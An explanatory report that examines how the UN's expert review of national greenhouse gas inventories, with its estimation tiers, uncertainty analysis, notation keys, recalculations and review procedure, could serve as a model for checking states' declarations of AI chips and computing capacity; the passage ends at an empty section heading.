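# Expert review of national greenhouse gas inventories as a model for checking states' AI compute declarations

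## What is a compute declaration, and why compare it with a greenhouse gas inventory?

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement of the AI chips, or the total computing capacity, that it owns or hosts. Several proposals for international AI agreements rely on these declarations, and each signatory would want a way to tell whether the others had counted honestly. Climate policy has dealt with a similar problem for about three decades. Industrialised countries send the United Nations a yearly national inventory, which estimates their greenhouse gas emissions and removals and includes the data and methods behind the estimate. International teams of experts check these inventories.

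### Accelerators and the H100-equivalent

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations behind AI models. Training or running a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. An accelerator does this parallel work far faster than the general-purpose processor in an office computer. Its performance is the number of operations it can complete per second, which depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits usually lets the same chip complete about twice as many operations per second.

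Whoever drafts the rules for declarations must decide which chips count as accelerators. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a technical supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, counts a chip if its "total processing performance" (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits per number) is at least 4,000 and that figure divided by the chip's area is at least 4. The A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021, is just above this boundary. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether somebody could use those to break an agreement.

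Simply counting accelerators would not do, because a new chip can be worth several old ones. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU accelerators that it supplies to Google, some 65% more than in the quarter before, yet the computing power of the shipments doubled, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore converts every type of chip into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

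$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$, and $p_i$ is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second on the maker's spec sheet ("dense" means that the chip does not skip zeros). In the example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of estimated shipments, a TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total above 15 million when the database opened. Broadcom's TPU shipments in that quarter of 2026 came to 2 million.

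Epoch AI acknowledges that a chip's specifications, on which the unit is based, can differ from its performance in use. The choice of unit also affects how fast capacity appears to grow. By one Epoch AI measure, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. Climate negotiators faced a similar choice. A national inventory adds up carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and several industrial gases by converting them all into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. By agreed convention, each gas is weighted by its warming effect over 100 years, though methane would count for much more over 20 years. National totals became comparable because every country used the same convention, and a compute treaty would have to fix its unit in the same way.

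### Owned, hosted or used

A state could declare the AI chips that its companies and agencies own, the chips on its territory, or what the chips are doing. These three rules can give very different results. Suppose an American cloud company puts chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location, and Chinese by use. If each government can choose its own rule, all three might count the same chips, or none of them might.

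Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to a handful of large American technology firms, but ownership can be unclear because outside investors or a data centre's developer sometimes hold a share through a joint venture. These firms often build abroad, so the owner's nationality is a poor guide to where the hardware is. Using customs records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI calculates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

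The company that uses a chip may not be the one that owns it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing capacity they use. Google's AI laboratory has no access to a large part of Google's chips, because the company rents them to other firms or needs them for other products. What a chip is used for can also change from hour to hour. A chip that runs a model for customers in the afternoon may be training a new model at night, and a list of hardware would not show the change.

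A national inventory covers the emissions that occur within a country's borders, whoever owns the factory. The country lists fuel sold to ships and aircraft for international journeys separately from the national total. Declaring chips by location would be the nearest equivalent. It would also be easier to check than declaring them by owner, because an inspector can visit a building and count what is inside, whereas ownership may run through several layers of companies. But a purely territorial rule would miss a state's access to chips rented abroad, which may be exactly what its rivals worry about.

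### What a treaty would do with the figure

The most straightforward use of a compute declaration is to check a cap. If states agreed to limit the computing capacity they hold, or the number of new chips they make, nobody could tell without an initial count whether a state had kept to the limit. Compute declarations are so far only proposed. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include caps on chip production, seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include some reporting of how holders use their chips.

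A treaty might instead impose no cap and require only that large stocks of accelerators be monitored. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the usual sequence. States first establish where the chips are, for instance by reporting them and letting inspectors confirm the report, and then monitor them so that they do not disappear. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that checking is needed because a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, since limiting it alone could put that state at a disadvantage.

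Such a scheme depends heavily on the opening declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control because states declare them on joining. If inspectors then track every new chip from the factory onwards, any hidden stock can only consist of chips that states left out of that declaration. They judge that finding these undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

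The figure could also determine when a treaty takes effect. An agreement to restrain AI would achieve little if the states with most of the chips stayed out, so its drafters might have it enter into force only once states with a given share of the world's computing capacity have joined. Climate law has two such rules.

### The climate agreements

The parent treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in 1992. Countries submit inventories to its secretariat under Articles 4 and 12. The heaviest reporting duties fall on the 43 Annex I Parties, the industrialised and transition countries (and the European Union) listed in the convention's first annex. In 2023 all of them supplied figures for the years up to 2021, according to UNFCCC (2023). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a separate body that governments set up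 in 1988 to assess climate science, writes the guidelines for estimating emissions, and the parties to the convention decide to use them. The IPCC does not review any country's inventory.

Two later agreements built on the convention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding limits, mostly as a percentage of their emissions in a base year, such as 92% for the European Community, 94% for Japan and 110% for Iceland. An error in an inventory could now decide whether a country had met its limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and nearly all countries, rich and poor, report through an "enhanced transparency framework", in use since 2024. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* explains that this framework also includes international review of the reports.

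The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both tied their entry into force to emissions. Kyoto required 55 parties, including Annex I Parties responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to the text in the United Nations treaty collection. The countries themselves had reported these emissions by the day they adopted the protocol. It entered into force only in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Paris required 55 parties with an estimated 55% of global emissions, so negotiators needed an emissions figure for every country in the world.

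UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* uses whatever figures each country had last reported. It gives China 20.09% of the total, based on 2005 data, and the United States 17.89%, based on 2013 data. India's figure is for 2000, and a few countries' figures go back to 1990. The table leaves out emissions and removals from land use, and it has no figures for five countries. Some entries are hard to believe. Niue, a Pacific island with roughly two thousand inhabitants, is listed at 4.4 million tonnes, apparently a thousandfold error, which puts it nearly level with Iceland. Sierra Leone is listed at 365 million tonnes, more than Argentina. A note under the table warns that the total "does not represent an accurate estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions".

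The table was good enough for its purpose. China and the United States together made up 38% of emissions, so without them, countries producing almost nine-tenths of the rest would have had to join. No plausible correction to the figures for Niue or Sierra Leone would have changed that. A rule weighted by computing capacity would need more recent data, because a chip count from ten years ago would leave out practically all the accelerators that matter today.

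### How far the likeness goes

A compute declaration and a greenhouse gas inventory both report national totals that cannot be measured directly and that a government has to assemble from many sources. The sources for emissions include power stations, refineries, farms and fuel dealers. The sources for compute would be cloud companies, AI developers, universities and the state's own agencies. Other states can check parts of each total from outside, but they cannot observe the whole.

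Independent estimates of AI chips are uncertain and incomplete. In most of the ranges Epoch AI gives for chip sales, the top figure is about twice the bottom one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but could identify the buildings that housed only 15%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that China's total is not yet known, and tries to estimate it both from the supply of chips and from the needs of Chinese AI models. A government could do better for its own territory, since it can compel companies to answer. Foreign experts could then examine the answers, roughly as they do for emissions.

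The proposal to use climate review as a model for checking compute declarations is this report's own, and it does not imply that writers on AI verification share that view. It rests on an analogy that may fail in three places.

One difference is secrecy. Anyone can download an industrialised country's greenhouse gas inventory, and much of the outside checking depends on that access. Epoch AI found that AI developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have. Governments have their own reasons for secrecy, since a rival could use a list of accelerators by building to learn a country's computing capacity and where it is located.

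The motives to deceive also differ. A country that misreports its emissions may save money or avoid embarrassment, whereas a state that hides accelerators might gain a military or economic lead over rivals who keep to the agreement. Whether a state gains by declaring too few chips or too many would depend on the rule. Under a fixed cap, it gains by declaring too few. If the cap is a percentage of the opening stock, as Kyoto's limits were of base-year emissions, it gains by declaring too many at the start. A state would also gain by overstating its stock if entry into force were weighted by compute, because a larger declared share makes it harder for the treaty to take effect without that state. Under any rule, a government that benefits from smuggled chips has little reason to declare them. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese ownership leave out accelerators smuggled in against American export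 controls, and its separate estimate of smuggled compute has to rely on indictments and investigative reporting.

Finally, AI computing capacity changes much faster than national emissions. A country's emissions usually change by a few per cent a year, so an inventory whose data end two years before its submission still describes the country fairly well. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and grew roughly sixfold in 2023. These rates are for new sales, but the total stock grows at close to the same rate. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips went out of service, an accurate declaration with the same two-year delay would cover about 16% of the capacity that existed when it was submitted.

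## How does a country estimate emissions it cannot measure directly?

A government cannot put a meter on every chimney, exhaust pipe and field, so it calculates most of its emissions from statistics. The methods are in the *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, which industrialised countries must use and which the IPCC has since supplemented. In its simplest form, an estimate multiplies two numbers:

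$$\text{emissions} = \text{activity data} \times \text{emission factor}$$

Activity data measure the scale of whatever causes the emissions, such as the tonnes of coal that power stations burn or the number of cattle on farms. An emission factor is the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases.

Take a country whose power stations burn 1,000,000 tonnes of bituminous coal in a year. If it has no data on the quality of its coal, it can use default values, which Garg, Kazunari and Pulles (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Guidelines' energy volume, list for more than fifty fuels. Burning a thousand tonnes of this coal releases 25.8 terajoules of heat (a terajoule, or TJ, is a trillion joules), and each terajoule comes with 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

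$$1{,}000 \text{ thousand tonnes} \times 25.8\ \frac{\text{TJ}}{\text{thousand tonnes}} \times 94.6\ \frac{\text{t CO}_2}{\text{TJ}} \approx 2.44 \text{ million t CO}_2$$

The calculation converts coal to energy first because the carbon in a tonne of coal varies a good deal with moisture and ash, while the carbon per unit of heat varies less. Bituminous coal holds 25.8 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule (a thousandth of a terajoule), and each kilogram of carbon becomes 44/12 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which gives the 94.6. The number 25.8 appears twice by coincidence. The defaults assume that all the carbon burns, and usually 99 to 100% of it does.

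Carbon dioxide from fuel is fairly easy to estimate because the compiler (the specialist who prepares the inventory) needs to know the fuel but hardly anything about the furnace. Methane and nitrous oxide are harder to estimate because the amounts a boiler or engine emits depend on its design and how well it is maintained, so an average emission factor may be inaccurate for a particular plant.

Activity data for fuel usually come from national energy statistics. The country that sells road fuel counts the emissions, even if the driver burns it in another country. This departs from the territorial rule, but nobody records how much fuel cars carry across borders, and using sales data ensures that only one country counts each litre.

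### Three tiers of method

The Guidelines offer three tiers of method. The coal calculation above is Tier 1, which uses international default factors. Tier 2 uses the same kind of fuel statistics, but with factors for the country's own fuels and technology. Tier 3 uses detailed models, or measurements from individual plants. The table below repeats the coal example at each tier, with invented values for Tiers 2 and 3.

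| Method | Coal burned (tonnes) | Heat (TJ per thousand tonnes) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes per TJ) | Estimate (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, defaults | 1,000,000 | 25.8 | 94.6 | 2.44 |
| Tier 2, national averages | 1,000,000 | 24.5 | 93.0 | 2.28 |
| Tier 3, plant A | 600,000 | 25.0 | 93.5 | 1.40 |
| Tier 3, plant B | 400,000 | 23.5 | 92.5 | 0.87 |

In this example, national data lower the estimate by about 7%, and plant data, which give a total of 2.27 million tonnes, change it little further. This is fairly typical of carbon dioxide. Garg and colleagues expect Tier 3 to help mainly with the other gases, and they consider continuous monitoring of chimney gases too expensive to justify for carbon dioxide alone. It can make sense where a plant already has monitors for other pollutants, or where its coal varies so much that fuel sampling would be unreliable.

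A country may use different tiers for different sources, and even for different gases from one source. For cars, it can often estimate carbon dioxide with a simple calculation from fuel sales, but it needs a model of the vehicle fleet to estimate methane and nitrous oxide. The model must still agree with the fuel statistics. If the kilometres driven in the model would require more petrol than filling stations sold, the compiler adjusts the kilometres, unless there is evidence that the sales figures are wrong.

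To choose a tier for each source and gas, compilers must follow a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. If every plant has reliable measurements, the compiler uses Tier 3. If only some plants have them, the compiler uses those measurements and estimates the remainder at a lower tier. If there are no measurements, the compiler can use a detailed model, provided that its fuel consumption matches the national statistics or an independent source. Failing that, the compiler uses Tier 2 if national emission factors are available. A country with none of these may use the international defaults only if the source is not a key category, meaning one large or uncertain enough to matter to the national total. For a key category, the compiler must collect national data.

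The reporting rules that governments adopted in 2013, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014), require only that a country "make every effort" to use the recommended method for a key category. If national circumstances prevent this, the country must explain why in its submission.

A country without its own factors can also look in the Emission Factor Database, the IPCC's online library. Anybody with suitable data can propose an entry. According to the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an editorial board checks whether proposals are scientifically robust, but compilers are responsible for their own use of the entries. Under the 2013 rules, a country that takes a factor from the database must show that it suits national conditions and is more accurate than the default. The defaults themselves draw heavily on earlier national reporting.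 The statistical analysis behind the 2006 values combined fuel data submitted by more than 33 industrialised countries, data from the International Energy Agency, and an early version of the database.

### How uncertain is the result?

Every inventory must include the uncertainty of its estimates. Compilers express this as a 95% confidence interval, a range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, and usually write it as plus or minus a percentage of the estimate. The default for fossil fuel statistics is ±5%.

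Suppose the coal tonnage in the example is uncertain by 5% and the emission factor, taken here per tonne of coal, by 7%. Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertainties*, give a formula for combining the uncertainties of numbers that a compiler multiplies together:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2} = \sqrt{5^2 + 7^2} \approx 8.6\%$$

The estimate is then 2.44 million tonnes, give or take about 0.21 million, or roughly 9%. This combined uncertainty is smaller than the 12% obtained by adding the two uncertainties, because two independent errors are unlikely to both be large and in the same direction. The formula would not hold if the errors were linked.

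The 7% is too low for a country that relies on defaults. Garg and colleagues give the heat content of bituminous coal a range of 19.9 to 30.5 TJ per thousand tonnes, or roughly ±20% around the default of 25.8. The range for carbon dioxide per terajoule is only about ±5%. Combining these with the 5% for tonnage in the same formula gives an uncertainty of about 22%. Measuring the heat content of its coal would improve this country's estimate far more than weighing the coal more carefully.

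To combine the uncertainties of different sources into one for the national total, the compiler uses a second formula, in which $x_i$ is the emissions from source $i$ and $U_i$ its percentage uncertainty:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sqrt{(U_1 x_1)^2 + (U_2 x_2)^2 + \dots + (U_n x_n)^2}}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

The next table applies it to an invented country with five sources. The last column is each source's share of emissions multiplied by its uncertainty, which gives that uncertainty as a percentage of the national total.

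| Source | Share of emissions | Uncertainty | Uncertainty as % of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | 50% | ±5% | 2.5 |
| Road transport | 30% | ±5% | 1.5 |
| Cement | 12% | ±5% | 0.6 |
| Methane from landfills | 5% | ±60% | 3.0 |
| Nitrous oxide from farm soils | 3% | ±200% | 6.0 |

The national total has an uncertainty of ±7.3%. Farm soils produce only 3% of the emissions but account for most of that uncertainty. If the country knew its soil emissions exactly, the uncertainty would fall to ±4.2%.

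This method, error propagation, can be done in a spreadsheet, but strictly speaking it requires errors to be fairly small and independent. Frey and colleagues put the size limit at a standard deviation of about 30% of the estimate, or a 95% interval of about ±60%. The uncertainty for the farm soils is far above that. A range of ±200% would also include negative emissions, which are impossible for a gas that the soil only releases.

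The alternative is Monte Carlo simulation. The compiler first gives each input a probability distribution, which can be lopsided, and specifies which inputs have correlated errors. A computer then picks a random value for each input and calculates the emissions. It repeats this until the average and spread of the results stop changing, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Frey and colleagues describe how Ogle and colleagues (2003) used 50,000 runs to estimate how much carbon American farmland gains or loses. Ogle and colleagues found that mineral soils gained an average of 10.8 million tonnes of carbon a year between 1982 and 1997, with a range of 6.5 to 15.3 million. About 90% of the uncertainty came from the factors for how farmers manage the land, so better soil maps would not have helped much.

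Emissions trends are often more certain than totals. If a country uses the same emission factor for 1990 and 2024 and it is 5% too high, both estimates for that source are 5% too high, but the percentage change between them is correct. Errors in activity data are less likely to cancel out, because the mistakes in one year's fuel statistics are usually largely unrelated to those in another's.

The stated range covers only random error, not sources that the compiler has forgotten, counted twice or left out on purpose. A government that omitted a large power station could report the same narrow range as an honest one, so a small percentage is not evidence of a truthful inventory. Frey and colleagues regard uncertainty analysis chiefly as a guide to which data a country should improve. Even honest countries' figures can be hard to compare. The IPCC acknowledges wide differences between national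 results that "are not easily explained", and warns that experts may be too optimistic about their own data. Moving to a higher tier can also raise the stated uncertainty, because the detailed method reveals problems that the simple one missed.

### Key categories

Better methods take more time and money, and no country can afford them for every source. The IPCC's *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (2006) therefore has the compiler rank the sources and sinks and concentrate on those at the top.

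In the basic version, Approach 1, the compiler sorts the categories from largest to smallest and adds up their shares until they reach 95% of the total. The compiler counts sinks as positive amounts. In the invented country above, coal power, road transport and cement come to 92%, and landfills bring the sum to 97%, so these four are key categories and farm soils are not.

The compiler also ranks categories by how much their emissions trend differs from the national total's, weighted by their size, again with a 95% cut-off. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) reports that industrialised countries' total emissions, excluding land use, fell by 31.0% over the period, while their transport emissions rose by 7.6%. An error in the transport estimate could therefore distort the overall trend more than the category's size alone would suggest.

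Approach 2 accounts for uncertainty by multiplying each category's share by its percentage uncertainty, as in the last column of the table. The compiler then works down the list until the categories account for 90% of the sum. Farm soils now come first, followed by landfills, coal power and road transport. Cement falls outside the 90% because the country knows its cement emissions well. The 2013 rules require industrialised countries to use Approach 1, both with and without land use, and encourage them to add categories using Approach 2. A country that used both approaches would treat all five sources as key.

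Besides a stricter choice of method, a key category gets additional domestic quality checks. People who had no part in preparing the inventory should also review key categories more thoroughly than minor sources before the government submits the figures.

### Quality criteria and gaps

UNFCCC's 2013 rules set five criteria for an inventory. Parties to the Paris Agreement now report under newer rules, which keep these criteria.

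*Transparency* means that the country explains its data, assumptions and methods clearly enough for others to repeat the calculation. Each country should put one national body in charge and keep an archive from which outside reviewers could reconstruct the estimates, down to the original data and any expert judgements. *Accuracy* means that, as far as anyone can judge, the figures are neither systematically too high nor too low, and that the country has reduced uncertainty as far as practicable. Under the Guidelines, compilers should therefore report their best estimate and not inflate it to be safe.

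An inventory is *consistent* if the country uses the same methods and data sources for every year, so that a change in the figures reflects a change in emissions. Inventories are *comparable* if all countries use the agreed methods and report each source under the same heading in the same tables. A country may use its own method instead if it is compatible with the Guidelines, well documented and scientifically sound. An inventory is *complete* if it covers the country's whole territory and every source, sink and gas for which there is an agreed method.

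Accuracy, consistency and comparability can conflict. If a country starts measuring its coal this year, its estimates become more accurate, but they are no longer consistent with those for earlier years unless it can correct those too. Letting countries use their own methods may improve accuracy but make their inventories somewhat harder to compare.

Few inventories are complete, and an empty cell in a table would be ambiguous. It could mean that there were no emissions, that nobody had looked, or that the government was keeping the number secret. Compilers must therefore fill such cells with one of five notation keys:

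- "NO", not occurring: the activity does not take place in the country.
- "NA", not applicable: the activity takes place but does not emit the gas in question.
- "NE", not estimated: there may be emissions, but the country has not calculated them.
- "IE", included elsewhere: the emissions are in the inventory under another heading, which the country should name.
- "C", confidential: publishing the figure could reveal business or military secrets.

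"Not estimated" is the key most open to abuse, so it comes with conditions. The country must explain why it has no estimate. It may leave out a source as too small to be worth the effort only if the likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total and no more than 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. All the sources it leaves out for this reason must together stay below 0.1% of the national total. Germany emitted about 650 million tonnes in 2024, so its limit for a single source is about 325,000 tonnes. For Russia, with 2.1 billion tonnes, the ceiling of 500,000 tonnes applies. Once a country has reported a source, it may not leave it out later.

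### Checking the total against fuel supply

The sector-by-sector method starts from the places where fuel burns. A country can also start from the other end, with the fuel that enters its economy. The Guidelines call this the reference approach. For each fuel the compiler calculates:

$$\text{apparent consumption} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports} - \text{international bunkers} - \text{stock increase}$$

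International bunkers are the fuel used for international voyages and flights. The compiler converts apparent consumption into carbon, subtracts the carbon stored in products such as plastics or bitumen, and assumes that the rest reaches the atmosphere. The compiler does not need to know who burned the fuel or in what kind of plant.

Suppose the country in the coal example mined 400,000 tonnes, imported 750,000, exported 100,000 and added 30,000 to its stockpiles. Its apparent consumption is 1,020,000 tonnes, which at the default values comes to 2.49 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The sector-by-sector figure was 2.44 million. The 2% gap is well within the uncertainty of the fuel statistics, but a gap of 20% would suggest that a large user was missing or that somebody had recorded imports wrongly.

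Under the 2013 rules, industrialised countries should make this comparison and report the result. The comparison covers only carbon dioxide from burning fuel, but this is a large share of total emissions. According to Garg and colleagues, the energy sector typically produces over 90% of a developed country's carbon dioxide and 75% of its greenhouse gas emissions.

The check is a useful but limited test of honesty. The comparison would reveal a power station missing from the sector-by-sector figures if its coal appeared in the mining or customs statistics, but not if the state kept that coal out of both sets of figures. The two calculations may also use the same factors for heat and carbon, in which case an error in those factors would affect both equally. Garg and colleagues call the reference approach only "relatively independent".

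Energy statisticians publish a "statistical difference" between a country's fuel supply and its recorded demand. Real data almost never match exactly, so Garg and colleagues treat a difference of zero as immediately suspect and recommend examining the quality of the data.

### Revising past years

Suppose the coal country uses Tier 1 until 2025, then finds by testing samples that the Tier 2 values in the first table are right. If it applied them only to the latest year, its emissions would seem to fall by 7% although it burned as much coal as before. The country must therefore recalculate earlier years back to the base year, which is 1990 for most industrialised countries, and publish and justify the revisions. The Guidelines include techniques for filling gaps where data for an early year no longer exist.

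Countries routinely recalculate their past emissions. By 7 August 2026, 42 of the 43 Annex I Parties had submitted that year's inventories (the United States had not), and UNFCCC reports that 41 of them had revised their emissions for 1990. Excluding land use, the revision was below 1% for 35 Parties, between 1% and 2% for five, and above 2% only for the United Kingdom, which lowered its figure by 2.28%. Upward and downward revisions largely cancelled out, so the group's 1990 total fell from 12.84 to 12.82 billion tonnes.

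Estimates for land use are much less settled. With land use included, only 21 Parties changed their 1990 totals by less than 1%, and eight changed them by more than 2%. Finland lowered its total by 12.95% and Iceland by 12.62%. Finland's total without land use rose by 0.03%, so nearly all of the revision must have come from its estimates for forests, soils and other land. Removals by forests also make the net total smaller, so a correction of the same number of tonnes is a larger percentage of it.

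These are new figures for emissions that took place 36 years earlier, and they can matter a great deal when a target refers to the base year. If a country has promised to halve its net emissions from their 1990 level and then lowers its 1990 estimate by 13%, the level it has to reach also falls by 13%. The same change of method will often lower its recent figures too, so the target may not become much harder to meet. But a government that could revise the base year without revising later years, or without explaining the change, could easily make its record look better.

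## How do international experts check a national inventory?

After a country submits its inventory, the UN climate secretariat runs standard checks, and then a team of foreign experts examines the data and methods. Governments set out this procedure in the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, part of decision 13/CP.20 of 2014. The Paris Agreement has since changed how often experts look closely at an inventory but kept the basic design.

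The 2014 guidelines call for a "facilitative, non-confrontational, open and transparent" review. It should give governments reliable figures on one another's emissions and help each country improve its reporting.

Suppose the coal-burning country from the earlier example submits its inventory on 15 April, the annual deadline. It sends a written report that explains its methods, and standard tables with the figures.

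### The secretariat's checks

The secretariat first checks whether the inventory is complete. Within three weeks it drafts a status report, which records whether the tables cover every required year, source and gas, and whether a notation key explains each empty cell. Staff also look for the uncertainty estimates, the comparison with fuel supply, and an explanation of any recalculation. The country has three weeks to comment. If it sends corrections or missing tables within six weeks of the due date, the secretariat takes them into account. The secretariat publishes the finished report on the UNFCCC website.

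Next, staff look for odd numbers. One of their main tools is the implied emission factor, which is a source's reported emissions divided by its activity data. If the coal country reported 25,800 terajoules of heat but only 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, its implied factor would be about 70 tonnes per terajoule, far below the default of 94.6. The country would probably have entered a wrong figure or left out some emissions. Like the comparison with fuel supply, this test would miss a power station if the country had left out both the station's coal and its emissions.

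The secretariat compares these factors with the country's own earlier figures and with those of other industrialised countries. It also compares activity data with other authoritative sources where they exist. It puts the results in a second document, the assessment report, and sends the country a draft at least seven weeks before the experts meet. The country again has three weeks to comment, and the experts receive both the report and the comments. They can also look up what earlier teams asked and how the country replied, because the guidelines require the secretariat to record these exchanges.

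### From the first questions to the published report

The experts should receive all the material a month before their review week and send their first questions two weeks before it. They concentrate on key categories, recalculations and problems that earlier teams raised. They would soon notice that the coal country uses Tier 1 default values for its largest source, and would ask why it has no national data. The country may answer that improving the estimate would cost a lot and hardly change the national total, and the team then considers this argument.

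At the end of the week, the team gives the country a list of provisional main findings, and the country has two weeks to clarify them. The team is meanwhile writing its report. The guidelines allow 20 weeks from the end of the review week to publication, as in this example with a review in mid-September:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Review week ends | – | 18 September |
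| Team drafts its report | 6 weeks | 30 October |
| Secretariat checks and edits the draft | 4 weeks | 27 November |
| Country comments | 4 weeks | 25 December |
| Team writes the final version | 4 weeks | 22 January |
| Secretariat publishes the report | 2 weeks | 5 February |

Even if everybody kept to these limits, the report would appear almost ten months after the country submitted its inventory. By then, the latest emissions in the inventory would be more than two years old. The guidelines also make the timetable conditional on "available resources".

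The team tries to agree on the report's text with the country before publication. If they cannot agree on an issue, the country may add its own explanation in a separate section, but it cannot veto the team's findings. The report should be no longer than 30 pages, including a two- to three-page summary. The secretariat sends it to the yearly conference of governments with any written comments from the country.

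### Desk reviews, central meetings and visits

Experts can review an inventory in three ways:

| Format | Where the experts work | Inventories per team | How often for one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | In their own countries | Up to two | At most once every three years |
| Centralised review | Together in one place | Up to four | In other years |
| In-country review | In the country under review | One | At least once every five years |

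A desk review is cheaper but narrower, and only experienced reviewers may do it. They check how the country has dealt with earlier problems and examine its key categories. They must also look at any recalculation that changed a category by more than 2% or the national total by more than 0.5%. The United Kingdom's recent revision of its 1990 total would be well above the 0.5% threshold. In a centralised review, the experts go through the whole inventory, but they still rely on the country's submission and its answers to their questions.

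On a visit, the experts can also follow what the guidelines call the "paper trail" from the collection of data to the published estimate. For coal power, this might lead from a power company's fuel records to the statistics office, then to the compiler's spreadsheet and the number in the table. The team also examines how the country divides responsibility among its agencies, how it keeps records, and whether it does its own quality checks. A later centralised review only has to identify changes in these arrangements.

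A team that finds serious problems can recommend a visit for the following year, giving its reasons and a list of questions. A country can also ask for a visit. But every visit, including the one due every five years, needs the country's consent, and the guidelines do not provide for a refusal. The country should give the team a place to work and the information it needs to confirm the figures. The team has no right to enter a power station or weigh the coal, so an in-country review is much closer to an audit of the compiler's office than to a weapons inspection.

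### Who the reviewers are

Governments nominate specialists to a roster of experts, and the secretariat picks a team from it for each review. International organisations can also nominate people, but the secretariat picks their nominees only if no government nominee has the necessary expertise. Reviewers serve in a personal capacity and do not represent the governments that nominated them. They may not review a country's inventory if they are nationals of that country, or if its government nominated or pays them.

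Reviewers must also pass an assessment. The secretariat offers training for it, but experts who skip the training must pass a similar test. For reviews under the Paris Agreement, there are separate exams on different subjects, held several times a year. UNFCCC's *BTR Reviewers Training Programme* (2026), the registration form for the year's third exam period, advises candidates to take no more than three exams at once. By June 2025 the secretariat had certified 1,700 experts, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025).

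Each team has two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I country and one from a non-Annex I country. They coordinate the team's questions, monitor its progress, and keep its review consistent with other teams' reviews. The secretariat tries to balance each team by region and to include someone who speaks the language of the country under review. A team with exactly the same members may not review a country twice in a row.

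These rules prevent a country from choosing its own reviewers, but reviewers are not entirely detached. Many have duties in their own governments, and some use what they learn from a review to prepare their own country's reports. A reviewer who expects foreign experts to review their own work next year knows which shortcuts compilers take, but may also be more lenient about them.

The guidelines twice forbid political judgement. The team can report that a country used the wrong emission factor for coal and that its estimate is probably too low as a result. The team would overstep its role by writing that the country should burn less coal, or that the government chose the factor to improve its image.

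### What reviewers can do about poor answers

A team cannot force a government to answer its questions. Countries "should make every reasonable effort" to reply, and may supply confidential data on condition that the reviewers keep it secret. If a country neither answers nor provides the data needed to judge its inventory, the team must assume that the country did not follow the reporting guidelines, and say so in the published report. A country therefore gains little by staying silent about a weak estimate.

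Reviewers may compare a country's activity data with authoritative outside sources, such as international energy statistics. If they find a large difference that the country has not explained, they should give it the outside data where possible. They may not base a recommendation in the report on data they cannot show the country. This protects governments from accusations they cannot answer, but it also rules out some good evidence. For example, if another state's intelligence service had good evidence of an undeclared power station, the team could not base a recommendation on it unless that state agreed to disclose it.

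A country may also admit a problem year after year without fixing it. If three successive reviews raise the same significant issue, the team must include a prominent paragraph in its report stating what the issue is, how many reviews have raised it, and that the country has not dealt with it. A team can do little more than this under the 2014 guidelines, whereas reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could replace a faulty estimate with their own. If a country sends no written report, the team should not review its inventory.

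### What changed under the Paris Agreement

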